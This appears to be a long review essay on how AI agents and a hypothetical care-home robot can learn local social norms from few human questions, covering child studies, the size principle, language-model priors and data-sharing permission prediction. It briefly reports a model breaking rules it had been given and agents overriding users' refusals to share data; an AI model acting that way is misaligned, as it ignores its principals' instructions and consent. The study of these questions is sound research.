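- A specific case to judge, such as stealing from a large company that wouldn't notice the loss, when the thief is in no immediate physical need.
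- A yes/no question at a more general level, such as whether it is acceptable to steal bread to feed a starving child.
- An open question, such as how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of the theft.

In all three topics, a comparison group spent up to five minutes describing their own views in writing. For the articles, one further group labelled random examples and another labelled examples chosen to cover different subjects. The main measure was how much the transcript raised the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answers, averaged over the five minutes, so a method scored higher if it obtained useful information early.

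In the bread task, GPT-4's predictions were significantly better with transcripts from any of the three forms of question than with no information about the person. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in all three topics, but the difference for bread was not statistically significant, with about 30 people per group. The model's questions showed the clearest advantage for the articles, where they did significantly better than labelled examples, especially when they were open. Participants generally found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and found judging cases or answering yes/no questions less demanding.

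The study supports asking people questions instead of having them write instructions, but it doesn't show how many moral judgements this saves, because Li and colleagues fixed the time rather than the number of questions, and the bread task had no group that judged cases from a prepared list. The comparison between forms was also less exact than the bits in the first table suggest, because participants could add whatever they liked. One person answered "yes" to the question about the starving child and explained that the theft would help a child in need, so a single yes/no question produced both a verdict and a reason.

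Part of the accuracy came from GPT-4's existing knowledge of people, which also helped it interpret short answers. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may ask better questions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

They also replaced the participants with language models that played people with different views. The simulated results predicted the human ones well for articles and email addresses, but not for bread. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies of query learning that simulate their respondents, at least when the questions are moral.

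### Corrections, whole rooms and hints

Bıyık (2025), in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, argues that comparisons avoid most of the problems of demonstrations but still require a lot of data. He proposes comparative language, in which a person says how a behaviour should change. Instead of choosing between two cleaning plans, the nurse might say "like that, but quieter". If she can ask for more or less of any of four features, her correction has eight possible forms and conveys up to 3 bits. It also tells the robot which feature she has in mind, whereas if she only chose a plan, the robot would have to guess whether the noise, the dirt or something else decided it.

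A question can also cover more or less of a robot's behaviour. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot had to reach a goal without breaking norms about where it could go. It learned faster and performed better when teachers judged whole rooms as acceptable or unacceptable than when they judged how it moved through a particular room.

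The set-up of a related paper suggests that the form of the question could greatly change how much human effort is needed. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used a grid of 50 squares in five colours, with some colours prohibited and one marking the goal. Simulated teachers responded to each move, in runs of up to 100 episodes with at most 100 moves each. But five yes/no questions, one for each colour, would be enough to establish which were prohibited.

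Judgements of single moves are also ambiguous. In some versions of the experiment, one score reflected both whether a move broke a norm and whether it brought the robot closer to its goal, so a low score could mean either that the move was forbidden or that it went the wrong way. A judgement of a whole room concerns only the norm, but it is useful only if the norm depends on the room. If staff object to vacuuming wherever someone is asleep, a robot told that the lounge is fine and the corridor isn't will learn the wrong rule.

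People seem to mix forms of teaching when they have the choice. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that human teachers both told a simulated robot what to do and judged what it had done, and that the mix depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. In simulations by Hsiung and colleagues, a teacher who gave instructions 70% of the time and evaluations 30% of the time best balanced reaching the goal with avoiding violations, though the exact proportions made a modest difference.

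Roy and Huang measured how many judgements a verbal hint saves when the other answers are yes/no labels. Their program, which learns rules about the order of events, can prompt a person to say whether the problem is an unwanted event, a missing event, a wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. It can then prompt for details, such as which event is missing and when it should occur.

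When the learner used correct hints about the kind of problem to restrict its search, the average number of labels fell from 12.5 to 10.5 in the simulated worlds (16%) and from 16.2 to 14.6 on arbitrary sequences (10%). Ten of the labels on arbitrary sequences were for the initial examples, which hints couldn't reduce, so the number of questions the learner chose itself fell from 6.2 to 4.6, or by about a quarter. But these counts don't include giving the hint, so the person answers at most about one question fewer overall. More detailed hints saved about two labels on the rules they applied to, and combining both kinds of hint saved hardly any more.

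The hints probably helped so little because the learner already needed few questions. A hint could help more where yes/no questions work badly, as with the one forbidden door among sixty. If a nurse says "it's on the east side, near the garden", the robot may have only five doors left to ask about.

### When people's rules and verdicts differ

People asked for rules and reasons may not know them. They may recognise an unacceptable case without being able to say what makes it unacceptable, or they may give a reason that doesn't match their own verdicts. In Li and colleagues' email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On average, GPT-4's predictions in that task were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information, although the difference may have been noise.

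People also overestimate how fully their written descriptions cover their views. In the bread task, participants rated their descriptions' coverage at an average of 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For the articles, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

These findings mostly show that stated rules are incomplete. The participant with the email addresses had probably just forgotten about universities. A robot can find such gaps by asking about cases that the stated rule doesn't obviously settle. A real contradiction is harder to deal with, because asking about more cases may not show which answer the person stands by.

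Li and colleagues told participants to go with their intuition about each test case, even if it conflicted with what they had said before, so their study can't settle whether a stated rule or a verdict on a case should count. That instruction makes sense for predicting what someone wants to read, but it is less obviously right for norms. Suppose a nurse says that the robot must never block the fire door, then lets it do so for a minute while she looks for a cable. She may regard her verdict as a lapse and the rule as binding. The robot should ask her which one stands instead of assuming the verdict does.

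In Roy and Huang's experiments, a learner that used hints about the kind of problem to exclude formulas needed 10 to 16% fewer labels when the hints were correct. When the hints were incorrect, it found the true rule in only 74 of 100 runs on arbitrary sequences and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds. With incorrect detailed hints, it succeeded in 58 of 100. The learner could instead use a hint only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. In the version that compares all rivals, incorrect hints then did no harm, but correct ones barely reduced the number of labels, from 16.2 to 16.0.

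A compromise is to treat the stated rule as a guess and test it. For the evening quiet time, two questions are enough to confirm the minute the nurse names, so the robot needs three in total instead of eleven. If there were only eight possible start times, this would save no questions. It also wouldn't help much with the sixty doors, because the robot would still have to check them one by one.

Different forms of question can also lead to different mistakes. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that combining several kinds of feedback might make each more informative, but that each kind may also have its own biases. If a nurse's stated rule agrees with her verdicts on cases, the robot has better evidence than if she had repeated the same kind of answer. If they disagree, the robot can use the disagreement to choose its next question.

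## Why can people infer a norm from a single example?

People often learn a norm from one remark or one scolding, and small children sometimes infer a norm from a single action that nobody has commented on. They can do this because they already expect norms to take certain forms, which leaves few candidates. The same expectations sometimes lead them to infer norms that don't exist.

### Three-year-olds and a puppet

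*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children would treat something an adult happened to do as a rule for everybody. In the first experiment, 48 three-year-olds in a German city met a hand puppet and practised correcting its mistakes in simple games. While the puppet slept, an adult took an object and a tool out of her bag, laughed in surprise and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing the object along with the flat end of a piece of wood. The puppet then woke up and got the same result in a different way. Each child saw four such tasks.

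The children were in three groups of 16. In the pedagogical condition, the adult looked at the child, said "Look!" and performed the action on purpose. In the intentional condition, a stranger working at the next table performed it on purpose but ignored the child. In the accidental condition, the stranger made the same movement by mistake and said "Oops!"

Schmidt and colleagues counted how often the children protested at what the puppet did. A child could protest by saying that the puppet should not do it that way, giving an instruction such as "Not like this!", demonstrating the adult's method, or complaining to an adult. The counts below are calculated from the average scores per child. The researchers had to drop one task from each experiment.

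| Condition | Tasks with a protest, experiment 1 | Tasks with a protest, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 25 of 64 (39%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |
| Intentional | 18 of 64 (28%) | 13 of 64 (20%) |
| Accidental | 6 of 64 (9%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |

In both experiments, children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no significant difference, though groups of 16 are too small to rule out an effect.

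The second experiment, with another 48 children, removed clues that might have suggested a right way to act. In the first, some of the tools were manufactured and seemed to have a purpose, and all came from the adult's own bag, as if she had chosen them. In the second, an adult found junk on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell and some crumpled paper, and put it in a rubbish bag. After the practice games she said she had nothing else with her, and then she or the stranger took out the junk and played with it. The children protested less than in the first experiment, but the pattern was the same.

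There is no norm about how to push a snail shell, so every protest in the table was a false positive. Schmidt and colleagues don't claim that children see a norm in every deliberate action. The actions in their study had no obvious purpose, so a child could easily think the purpose was to do them in that particular way.

The protests are also an imperfect measure of what the children believed. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to object, which would make the counts too low. But the counts include children who silently showed the puppet the adult's method, and who may only have been offering a tip. The accidental condition doesn't fully rule out that explanation, since a child has little reason to recommend an action that was an accident.

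A robot that learned this way might see the cleaner park her trolley on the left once, then object when a colleague parks on the right. The robot could avoid this mistake by asking once whether the side matters. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer agent made a similar mistake when it copied its group's verbal tics.

### Older children in a new neighbourhood

*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) tested quick inference in a more realistic setting. The researchers showed 99 Boston-area children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of eleven scenes from an invented neighbourhood. In one version, the actors binned their litter and handed back dropped money, while in the other, the same actors littered and pocketed the money.

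The children then estimated how many residents would do each of five things, including three that the slides hadn't shown, such as recycling. Those who saw the antisocial version expected about half the residents to behave badly and only a minority to behave well, and their low expectations extended to the three unseen behaviours. When they divided 13 quarters between themselves and a child from that neighbourhood, they gave away a median of five, compared with six among children who saw the other version.

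Schroeder and colleagues say the children inferred "descriptive norms", meaning what most people do. In the stricter sense, a norm also requires that people object when someone breaks it, and the children didn't have to say what the residents would object to. The children's own views on whether littering is acceptable did not change. The smaller gifts may not show conformity either, since the children may have wanted to punish a neighbourhood they disliked.

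### The size principle

Bayesian learning theory offers an explanation of how a few examples can support a definite conclusion. Suppose one wing of the care home has 24 doors, 12 of them bedroom doors. Staff have objected three times to the robot's vacuuming, always when it was outside a bedroom. The robot considers a narrow norm that forbids vacuuming outside bedrooms and a wide one that forbids it outside every door.

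Both norms fit the three objections. But if the wide norm were true and objections were equally likely at all 24 doors, the chance that all three would happen outside bedrooms is (1/2)³, or one in eight. Under the narrow norm it is certain. The objections therefore favour the narrow norm by

(24/12)³ = 8 to 1.

If the robot thought the two norms equally likely beforehand, it should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, or 89%. The general rule, called the size principle, is that n examples favour a norm that covers s cases over one that covers S cases by a factor of (S/s)ⁿ, provided that both fit all the examples. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the rolls favour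 the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

The size principle applies only if the examples are drawn from the violations, as they are when people point out breaches. If the robot had picked three bedroom doors itself and asked about each, the nurse would have said "no" three times under either norm, and the answers would not have favoured the narrow one. But a robot that can ask doesn't need the principle here. One question about an office door would show which norm holds, whereas the three objections leave an 11% chance that it is the wide one.

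### Why people read rules as forbidding acts

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people usually take a moral rule to forbid causing a bad outcome, but not letting it happen. Some theorists attribute this distinction to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. The paper argues that children could infer the distinction from the little evidence they get.

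A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule that also forbids allowing it. As May explains, adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. If the rule were to keep all promise-breaking to a minimum, it would be odd that no example ever concerned a child who failed to stop someone else from breaking a promise. Similarly, if staff only ever object to the robot's own noise, the robot should conclude that it mustn't make noise in the rest hour, not that it must also shut the door on a loud television.

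*Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, describes the experiments. When participants saw examples in which someone's action caused an outcome, they extended the rule to similar actions and outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. They learned that the rule covered omissions only if the examples included some.

These results fit the size principle, but participants could have preferred narrow rules all along. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested the principle more directly by varying how much narrower the narrow rule was. The study showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants learned that four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were breaking a rule, and then judged whether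 a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

The smaller the first group, the more surprising the coincidence would be if the rule applied to everyone. The second and third columns of the table show what the size principle implies for a learner who starts with no preference between the two rules.

| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Support for a rule about that group only | Probability that the rule covers the other group too | Participants' judgements that it does |
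|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The judgements changed in the right direction but much less than the principle implies. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may be biased towards rules that apply to everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the four examples were a random sample, which would weaken the inference.

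In a second study of 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, but the five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone regardless. This counts somewhat against the claim that young children learn rules through the size principle, although the study tested whom a rule covers, not whether it forbids allowing an outcome.

### Expectations about what rules are like

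The size principle is also weak with only one example. If the wide norm covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, a single violation favours the narrow norm by only 2 to 1, so a learner who began undecided would still give the wide norm a one-in-three probability. Yet participants in the 2016 experiments inferred from one violation that a rule was "act-based", meaning that it forbade people from intentionally producing an outcome but not from allowing it.

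Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people expect a new rule to be act-based because most of the rules they have encountered are act-based. This expectation is an overhypothesis, a belief about what kinds of hypotheses tend to be true. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955.

An overhypothesis can let a learner infer more from one example. Suppose the learner starts by treating every possible share of act-based rules, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After seeing n rules, k of them act-based, the learner should expect the next one to be act-based with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One violation that fits both readings then doubles the odds in favour of the act-based one.

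| Rules learned earlier | Probability that a new rule is act-based | The same, after one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Three act-based | 80% | 89% |
| None | 50% | 67% |
| One that also forbids allowing | 33% | 50% |
| Three that also forbid allowing | 20% | 33% |

The experiments by Ayars and Nichols follow the same pattern. In the first experiment, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, three consequence-based rules had more influence than one. In the third, participants saw either act-based laws or laws that punish people even for accidents. Those who saw the laws about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule also applied to accidents.

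The experiments show that people's expectations about rules respond to evidence, but not that the original bias came from experience, because an innate bias that evidence can override would produce the same results. It's also surprising that three rules made a difference to adults who must have learned thousands. By the formula above, someone who had met 1,000 act-based rules and then three others would still give the next one a 99.6% chance of being act-based. Perhaps people keep separate expectations for separate settings, and treat an experiment as a new setting.

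A robot could gain something similar by working in several homes. The quiet hours may differ between homes, but if the norm has always depended on who was asleep, the robot can check that first in a new home. It could also take its first expectations from a language model.

### Learning how a group weighs people's interests

Expectations can also concern how much people care about different things. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a simulated learner that watches people trade one person's welfare against another's. It doesn't learn separately how much each person cares about every other person. Apart from any special feelings between two individuals, it assumes that the weight person i gives to person j is

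a(i, j) = Σ w_p f_p(i, j),

where the sum runs over kinds of relationship, f_p is 1 if relationship p holds between the two and 0 if it doesn't, and w_p is the weight that person i gives to that relationship. The relationships are being relatives, belonging to the same group, simply being people, returning each other's favours, and belonging to a wider community of cooperators. A sixth weight covers the person's own interests.

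For a society of 20 people, this replaces 380 values (one for each person's attitude to each other person) with 120 weights. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, spread around an average that it has to infer. It can therefore make predictions about someone it has hardly observed from what it knows about the rest of the group. The model is hierarchical because it learns about individuals and their group at the same time.

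Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that a few observations are enough to roughly estimate people's weights, but the results they show are for 500 observations (an average of 25 per person), 1,000 and 2,000. The learner soon had good estimates for its relatives and its own group, but it remained unsure about the other group, which it rarely observed. The evidence is sparse compared with the range of situations the learner can then judge, but far more than a single example. All of it came from simulated people whose choices followed the model's own assumptions.

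In the corridor example, the robot needed seven questions to find a nurse's weight on quiet to within 0.01 when the weight could be anything from 0 to 1. If earlier nurses all had weights between 0.6 and 0.8, the robot could start from that range and would need only five questions for the next nurse. The risk is the same as with the three-year-olds. If the new nurse's weight is really 0.3, a robot that has ruled out everything below 0.6 will never find it.

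### Where do the candidate rules come from?

These studies make learning look easier than it is, because the experimenters supply most of the possible rules. The island has two groups and one relevant item of clothing, and Ayars and Nichols mainly wanted to know which of two types a new rule belonged to. Choosing between two candidates requires at most one bit of information. The theory also assumes that learners already understand intention and causation.

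The size principle can mislead a learner that considers more candidate norms. Suppose the robot also considers a norm that forbids vacuuming outside room 12, where staff first objected, but nowhere else. That norm covers one door, so the single objection favours it over the bedroom norm by 12 to 1. To avoid such overly specific conclusions, the robot needs a prior that makes them unlikely, which the size principle doesn't provide.

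Real moral rules are also more complicated than the ones in the experiments. May points out that parents tell children not to lie but seldom state the exceptions, which children probably learn from experience and some deliberation. He adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

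Defenders of the theory can reply that every learner needs a hypothesis class, so needing one is not a special weakness of this theory. The experimenters also didn't supply every candidate rule, since Partington and colleagues had participants state the island's rule in their own words as well. The share who described a rule for everyone rose from 30% when the violators' group made up a fifth of the population to 78% when it was the whole population. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people could learn the principles themselves from a larger set of possibilities, although their simulation doesn't test this. I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the theory, but the robot's designers still have to provide the candidates and a sensible prior, and a complicated norm will still take more than one example.

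Judgment Misguided raises a different objection, that learning a rule isn't the same as understanding its purpose. Reading a rule narrowly makes sense if the rule is arbitrary, but someone who knows its purpose can see where to extend it and where it fails. If the nurse explains that vacuuming is forbidden because people are asleep, the robot can work out that it shouldn't play loud warning beeps either, and that it may vacuum once everyone is up. It couldn't have inferred either from any number of objections to vacuuming in the rest hour.

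## How many judgements can a pretrained language model save?

People judge a new rule using the rules they already know. A language model can give an agent similar background knowledge, because people write a great deal about what is rude, noisy, kind or forbidden. If the model already contains the norm, the agent only has to ask people whether it applies here, which can remove most of the questions when the local norm is common. When the model is confidently wrong, the agent either needs more questions than it would with no prior or stops before asking any.

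### Norms that text already contains

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict everyday American norms. They had 555 people in the United States each rate 50 of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and came closer to them than any single participant's ratings did. Three models that the researchers tested later in 2025 came closer than 96% to 98.7% of participants.

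The comparison favours the models, because their prompt asked for the group's average while participants gave their own ratings. People might have done better if they had tried to guess the average. Still, GPT-4.5 needed no new judgements to approximate averages computed from 27,750 ratings.

GPT-4.5's mistakes could affect how a robot relying on it behaves. The model rated reading in church at 2.7, compared with a human average of 6.4, and waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, compared with 7.7. Different models also tended to make the same errors, so consulting a second model is a poor substitute for asking a person.

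### How a prior changes the number of questions

Suppose the robot considers two norms for the rest hour, "no vacuuming" and "vacuuming is fine". It assumes that each answer from staff is correct 80% of the time, so each answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After n answers that all support the same norm, the odds in its favour are

prior odds × 4ⁿ.

The robot stops asking when one norm reaches a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The table shows how many correct answers the robot needs for the true norm to reach that threshold.

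| Prior probability of the true norm | Prior odds | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 |
| 50% (no help from the model) | 1 to 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 6 |

A robot that gives the true norm a probability of 1% never asks the six questions in the last row, because it gives the wrong norm 99%, which is already above its stopping point. Designers can prevent this by capping the prior at 90%. The robot then asks one question when the language model is right and four when it is wrong.

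A prior can save more questions when there are more candidate norms. The four yes/no facts about the corridor allowed 65,536 possible norms, and learning one took 16 questions. If answers are reliable and the robot can always find a question that splits the remaining probability in half, it needs about log₂(1/p) questions, where p is the prior probability of the true norm. The robot therefore needs two questions if the language model gives the true norm a probability of one in four, and about 20 if the model gives it one in a million, which is four more than with no prior.

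### Predicting what people will let an agent share

An AI agent that books a flight may need a name, a date of birth, a passport number and a credit card. If it asks permission for every item, it saves the user little effort. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how well a language model could predict users' answers. The answers are individual preferences, but people's decisions overlapped a good deal, as they would if they shared a norm.

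The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests, such as retrieving tax details, and decided which pieces of data the assistant could share with which tool. For each piece, they could choose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini predict these decisions from a description of the user's age, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, along with some of the user's earlier decisions. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt without further training. The final system also used other people's decisions. The table shows its accuracy on requests it had not seen. The accuracies in the third and fourth rows follow from the error rates that Wu and colleagues report.

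| Earlier requests in the user's history | Accuracy | Share of refusals it would have overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, more than all the later ones combined. But each request covered several pieces of data, so these first requests contained an average of roughly eight judgements per person.

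Users chose "always share" in 69.3% of the test decisions, so an assistant that shared everything would have exceeded the 66.9% accuracy. But it would also have overridden every refusal, whereas the model without any history overrode fewer than a third. The prior was therefore useful, though overall accuracy doesn't show it.

The test also left out every decision where the user had chosen to be asked next time. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of data and "never share" for 10.7%, so more than half of their decisions were excluded. These were probably harder to predict, and users wanted to be asked about them anyway.

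### What other people's decisions add

Wu and colleagues used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping and film recommendations, to predict a user's missing decisions from those of participants who had chosen similarly. For example, if a user and a group of others have all refused to share bank details and passport scans, and the others have also refused to share a driving licence, the system predicts that the user will refuse too.

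Collaborative filtering alone reached 83.3% accuracy, the language model alone 84.4%, and the two together 85.1%. Other people's decisions added 0.7 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that already had the user's own history. They were more useful for avoiding unwanted sharing, reducing the proportion of overridden refusals from 17.9% to 15.2%.

The combination worked only because the researchers gave the language model just the most reliable recommendations, which covered 35% of requests. Adding the rest lowered its accuracy. The language model also tended to follow wrong recommendations. Unlike collaborative filtering, though, a language model can make predictions about a kind of data that nobody has been asked about.

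A robot could use the answers of nurses in other homes in the same way. Those answers would help most with a nurse whose judgements resemble those of people the robot already knows. Average accuracy was only 69.7% for the 20% of Wu and colleagues' users who were hardest to predict, and 49% for one user who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

### Asking only when confidence is low

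An agent can act when it is confident in its prediction and ask the user when it isn't. Wu and colleagues' system was 94.4% accurate on predictions with a confidence above 0.91, but these covered only 25.9% of decisions. The user would have to make the other 74.1%.

For 1,000 decisions, the two policies compare as follows, if the user's own answers are always right:

| Policy | Questions | Wrong decisions |
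|---|---|---|
| Predict everything | 0 | 149 |
| Ask whenever confidence is 0.91 or below | 741 | 15 |

Avoiding one mistake takes about five and a half questions. The system's predictions below the threshold were still right about 82% of the time, so most of the questions would only confirm them.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the mistake. If c is the agent's confidence, L the cost of a wrong decision and Q the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

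(1 − c) × L > Q.

A threshold of 0.91 therefore implies that a mistake is about eleven times as bad as asking a question. That threshold might be too low for a passport number and too high for a favourite film. The care-home robot could act on 80% confidence when the worst outcome is a few crumbs left until noon, but still ask when it is 98% confident before vacuuming outside a dying resident's room. Wu and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for different users and areas of life.

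The rule works only if the agent's confidence predicts its accuracy, and the language model's confidence did this less well than collaborative filtering's. On its own, the model was 89.9% accurate on the 18.8% of decisions where it reported the most confidence. Collaborative filtering, whose confidence came from the pattern of people's past decisions, was 95.8% accurate on its most confident 27.3%.

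A robot that asks only when it is unsure will also miss cases where its prior is confidently wrong. It should therefore ask about a small random sample of the cases it is sure of too. This takes few questions and may be its only way to discover that this household's norms are different.

### Finding the cases that experts should judge

Google's advertising team has used a language model to select cases for experts to judge. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the team trained models to recognise advertisements that break company policy, such as clickbait. The policy is written down, but experts still have to interpret it, and they don't always agree.

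A language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless, given only a description of what to look for. A program then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the program picks pairs of similar ads with different labels, because the model has probably mislabelled at least one of them or is drawing a very fine distinction. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that represent a larger area of the collection. Experts judge the selected ads, and the team uses some of their answers to fine-tune the model (train it further) and the rest to test it. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

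Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is useful when one answer is much more common than the other. If two judges each call 5% of ads clickbait, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement on 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

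The team compared models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with models trained on 250 to 450 ads labelled by experts. It ran the comparison on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano that differ in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Model | Task | κ with experts after 100,000 crowd labels | κ with experts after 250–450 expert-labelled ads |
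|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Simpler | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Simpler | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Only the larger model improved. The smaller one did equally badly with either set of labels, so it needed fewer labels but would have little practical use. Even the larger model stayed well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the harder one.

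The number of human judgements was higher than the headline suggests. Testing used about 250 more ads for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one, and the experts worked in pairs. If two experts rated every ad, they made about 1,300 judgements for the simpler task and 800 for the harder one. The number of training examples fell by a factor of between 220 and 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no results.

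The experiment also changed both who labelled the ads and which ads they labelled. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed experts to label randomly chosen ads and crowd workers to label the confusable ones. Without those groups, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of ads.

The selection and the expert labels probably both mattered. Fewer than 1% of Google's ads are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain at most four or five examples, compared with about 180 in the selected set. Some kind of selection was necessary, though taking more of the ads that the first model had called clickbait might also have worked. Expert labels mattered because the selected ads were hard to judge. On these ads, crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang also report that the method reliably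 beats crowd labels only when the labellers' kappa is above 0.8. In the care home, a robot should therefore ask an experienced nurse about borderline cases, rather than whoever is nearby.

A model can also use new judgements without retraining. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, retrieved relevant examples and added them to the model's prompt, which let them enforce the policy against new kinds of violation within days.

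### Adapting to a group from a few examples

An agent in a new group has to notice where local norms differ from what its prior predicts. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested small language models on this in simulated conversations. Each model had a goal, such as obtaining a favour, and talked to a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. Another language model then scored the tested model 1 for following the relevant norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it.

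In the most successful version, the model used the conversation and the score to write down the norm, such as presenting business cards with both hands, in notes it could consult in later conversations. When the models repeated the same scenes, all six scored higher, by 0.07 to 0.18 points. Most of the improvement came after a single round, and a third round didn't consistently add more.

One verdict per scene was therefore enough for some improvement, but much of it came from repeating the same scenes. In new scenes from the same cultures, the notes raised the scores of the two models tested by 0.12 and 0.06 points. Large and small models wrote notes that were about equally close to the true norms, at least in two of the three model families, but the larger models behaved better. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same gap between knowing a rule and following it when it broke rules it had been given.

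Liu and colleagues also reversed some norms, for example so that people owed special respect to children instead of seniors. Without notes, their best model averaged −0.42 on the reversed norms and 0.13 on the real ones. With notes, its average on the reversed norms rose to −0.03. The notes helped even though the model's prior favoured the opposite norms, but the score was still lower than for the real norms without notes. There were only 15 scenes with reversed norms, so the exact figures are unreliable.

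Larger models can have the same difficulty. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) asked eight models to write the next message in each of 38 invented group chats. Every chat had an unstated norm, which its members demonstrated two or three times. In one type of group, people responded to bad news with a practical suggestion and never with sympathy. On average, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of chats, or 46.1% when the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern. With that hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

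These scores are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which a typical assistant's reply would break the norm. The scores therefore show what happens when the prior is wrong, not how often it is wrong. The automatic scoring was also stricter than a human checker, accepting 29 of 100 sampled replies when the checker accepted 38.

The large gains for two models show that the examples contained enough information. Those models had mostly failed to treat the group's behaviour as a reason to change their own. Adding five sentences to the prompt, including the hint about a local pattern, required no human judgements and more than doubled Gemini's score. Designers should try such instructions before having a robot ask more questions.

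The chats also show why an agent can't always detect a wrong prior by checking whether its answers are consistent. GPT-5.5 wrote three replies to each of the 38 chats under the ordinary prompt, and in at least 21 chats all three broke the norm. Arbitrary rules, such as those in *NormGym*, are harder still, because general text can't indicate which one a group has adopted.

### Whose norms the prior contains

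The strong results of Strimling and colleagues concern the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios.

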